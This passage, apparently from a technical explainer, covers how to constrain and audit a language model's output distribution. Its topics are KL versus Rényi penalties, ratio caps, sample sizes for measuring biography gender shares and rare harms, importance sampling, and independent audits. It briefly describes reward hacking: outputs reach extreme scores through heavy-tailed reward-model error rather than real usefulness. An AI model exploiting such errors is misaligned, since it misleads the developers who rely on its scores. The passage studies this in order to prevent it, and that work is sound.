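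Their remedy replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of p(x)/a(x) over the new model's outputs. For the four models in the table it is 0.27, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.22, so the penalty no longer falls almost to zero as the outputs become more extreme. In both experiments, the second reward model's score levelled off instead of collapsing. Part of this may come from a stronger penalty, since they used the same β throughout and the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence at orders above 1. Their guarantee covers only tails that fall like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. If a score exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5), the order-2 divergence can approach zero as well.

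A limit on the ratio p(x)/a(x) is simpler, and the blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends a similar cap on odds ratios. With a maximum ratio of 20, a model gets the highest average score by drawing all its outputs from the top-scoring 5%, which gives about 8.9 in the example. A developer can also limit the average of the squared feature. If a model reaches a higher average through a few outputs with scores near t, the average square grows in proportion to t, so this limit rules out the most extreme outputs. *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) proves that an I-projection exists under a mild condition of this kind, which concerns averages of the feature raised to a power slightly above 1.

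Features that are always 0 or 1 avoid the problem, because replacing 1% of the outputs can change the average by at most 0.01. More generally, if a feature's values span a range R, changing its average by Δ requires a divergence of at least 2(Δ/R)², by Pinsker's inequality. Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% therefore requires at least 0.36 nats, whichever classifier is used. The bound is useful only when the range is small compared with the change the developer wants, so it is useless for a score that runs up to a million. Clipping such a score at a sensible maximum makes the range small enough.

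A bounded feature can still measure the wrong property. For example, a developer could turn a heavy-tailed score into a yes-or-no feature by setting a threshold, then require every output to exceed it. Kwa and colleagues show that if the score's error is independent of usefulness and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average usefulness of the outputs that pass falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. At high thresholds, nearly all of these outputs pass because of a large error.

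### How many outputs a check takes

Measuring a share near 50% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.25/0.03², or about 1,070 outputs. If the constraint applies to each type of prompt, each type needs that many. Checking the 39 occupations that Jiang and colleagues used would therefore take about 42,000 outputs. They used 100 per occupation, which leaves a margin of error of nearly 10 points for each. Even with 1,070 outputs per occupation, if all 39 true shares were exactly right, about two of the measured shares would still be off by more than 3 points by chance.

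The 1,070 outputs also need correct labels. If a classifier takes little compute to run, the developer can measure the share it flags on a very large sample and ask people to label only some of the flagged and unflagged outputs. With the earlier classifier and 63% of outputs flagged, about 330 human labels, most of them for flagged texts, give the same margin. This saving depends on the classifier missing very few women. If training may have changed how many it misses, the developer should also label a few hundred unflagged texts.

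Limits on rare harms take far more outputs to check. If a model produces something harmful with probability p, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in n independent ones is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean sample of 3,000 shows only that the rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean outputs. If a classifier misses a fifth of the harmful outputs, the upper bound on the rate rises to 3.75/n. False alarms are a bigger practical burden. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, people have to check about 3,000 of the three million.

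Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the rate of a known kind of harm. The tester samples from a second model that produces the harm more often, then weights each output by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the second model. Suppose the harm occurs in one in a million of the tested model's outputs and 10% of the second model's. A thousand samples from the second model then contain about 100 cases, as many as 100 million outputs from the tested model would. If the weights are similar for all the cases, the estimate is accurate to about 10%. The estimate will usually be too low if the tested model has a form of the harm that the second model almost never produces.

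Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used another form of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause a rare output. On small models it did better than extrapolating from the network's internal activations, and both beat plain sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful response. They then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many prompts. Such forecasts assume that the new prompts resemble the ones already tested.

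Real prompts often include a different mix of types from test prompts. Suppose 0.1% of test prompts are of a dangerous type, and a sample of 3,000 produces no harmful answers. The sample contains about three prompts of that type, and three harmless answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate of up to 63% for that type. If 10% of real prompts are of that type, the overall harm rate could be 6.3%, although the test seemed to show that it was below 0.1%. To rule this out, the tester has to sample each important type separately and weight the results by how often each occurs in use.

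### Breaches that no single output shows

One set of instructions for making a poison proves that a model broke a rule against giving any, but neither one biography of a man nor a short run of them proves that it broke a rule that half of its biographies should be about women. About one in a thousand users who ask a compliant model for ten biographies will get none about women. Some of those users may reasonably complain, and the developer could truthfully reply that the model was working as specified. A model that had never changed from writing 7.4% of its biographies about women would give the same result to 46% of users, but a single complainant can't tell which model they have.

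An outside auditor who can query the model freely can check a per-prompt constraint without the developer's cooperation, provided the developer has stated the prompt, the target, the permitted margin and what counts as a biography of a woman. If the true share of biographies about women is 40% instead of 50%, about 200 outputs for a given prompt are enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The auditor should label the outputs independently, since the developer's classifier might well give a figure of 50% for a model that writes about women 25% of the time.

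A pooled constraint is harder to check from outside because it depends on what users ask for, and usually only the developer has records of that. An auditor can still use complaints to choose which prompts to test, but people mostly report bad results, so complaints are a poor basis for estimating the share of outputs with a given feature.

If the developer publishes the prompts for an audit, it can also train on them. Good results on published prompts don't guarantee good results on others, as Smith and colleagues found with the professions they left out of training. An auditor therefore needs to keep some prompts secret until the test.
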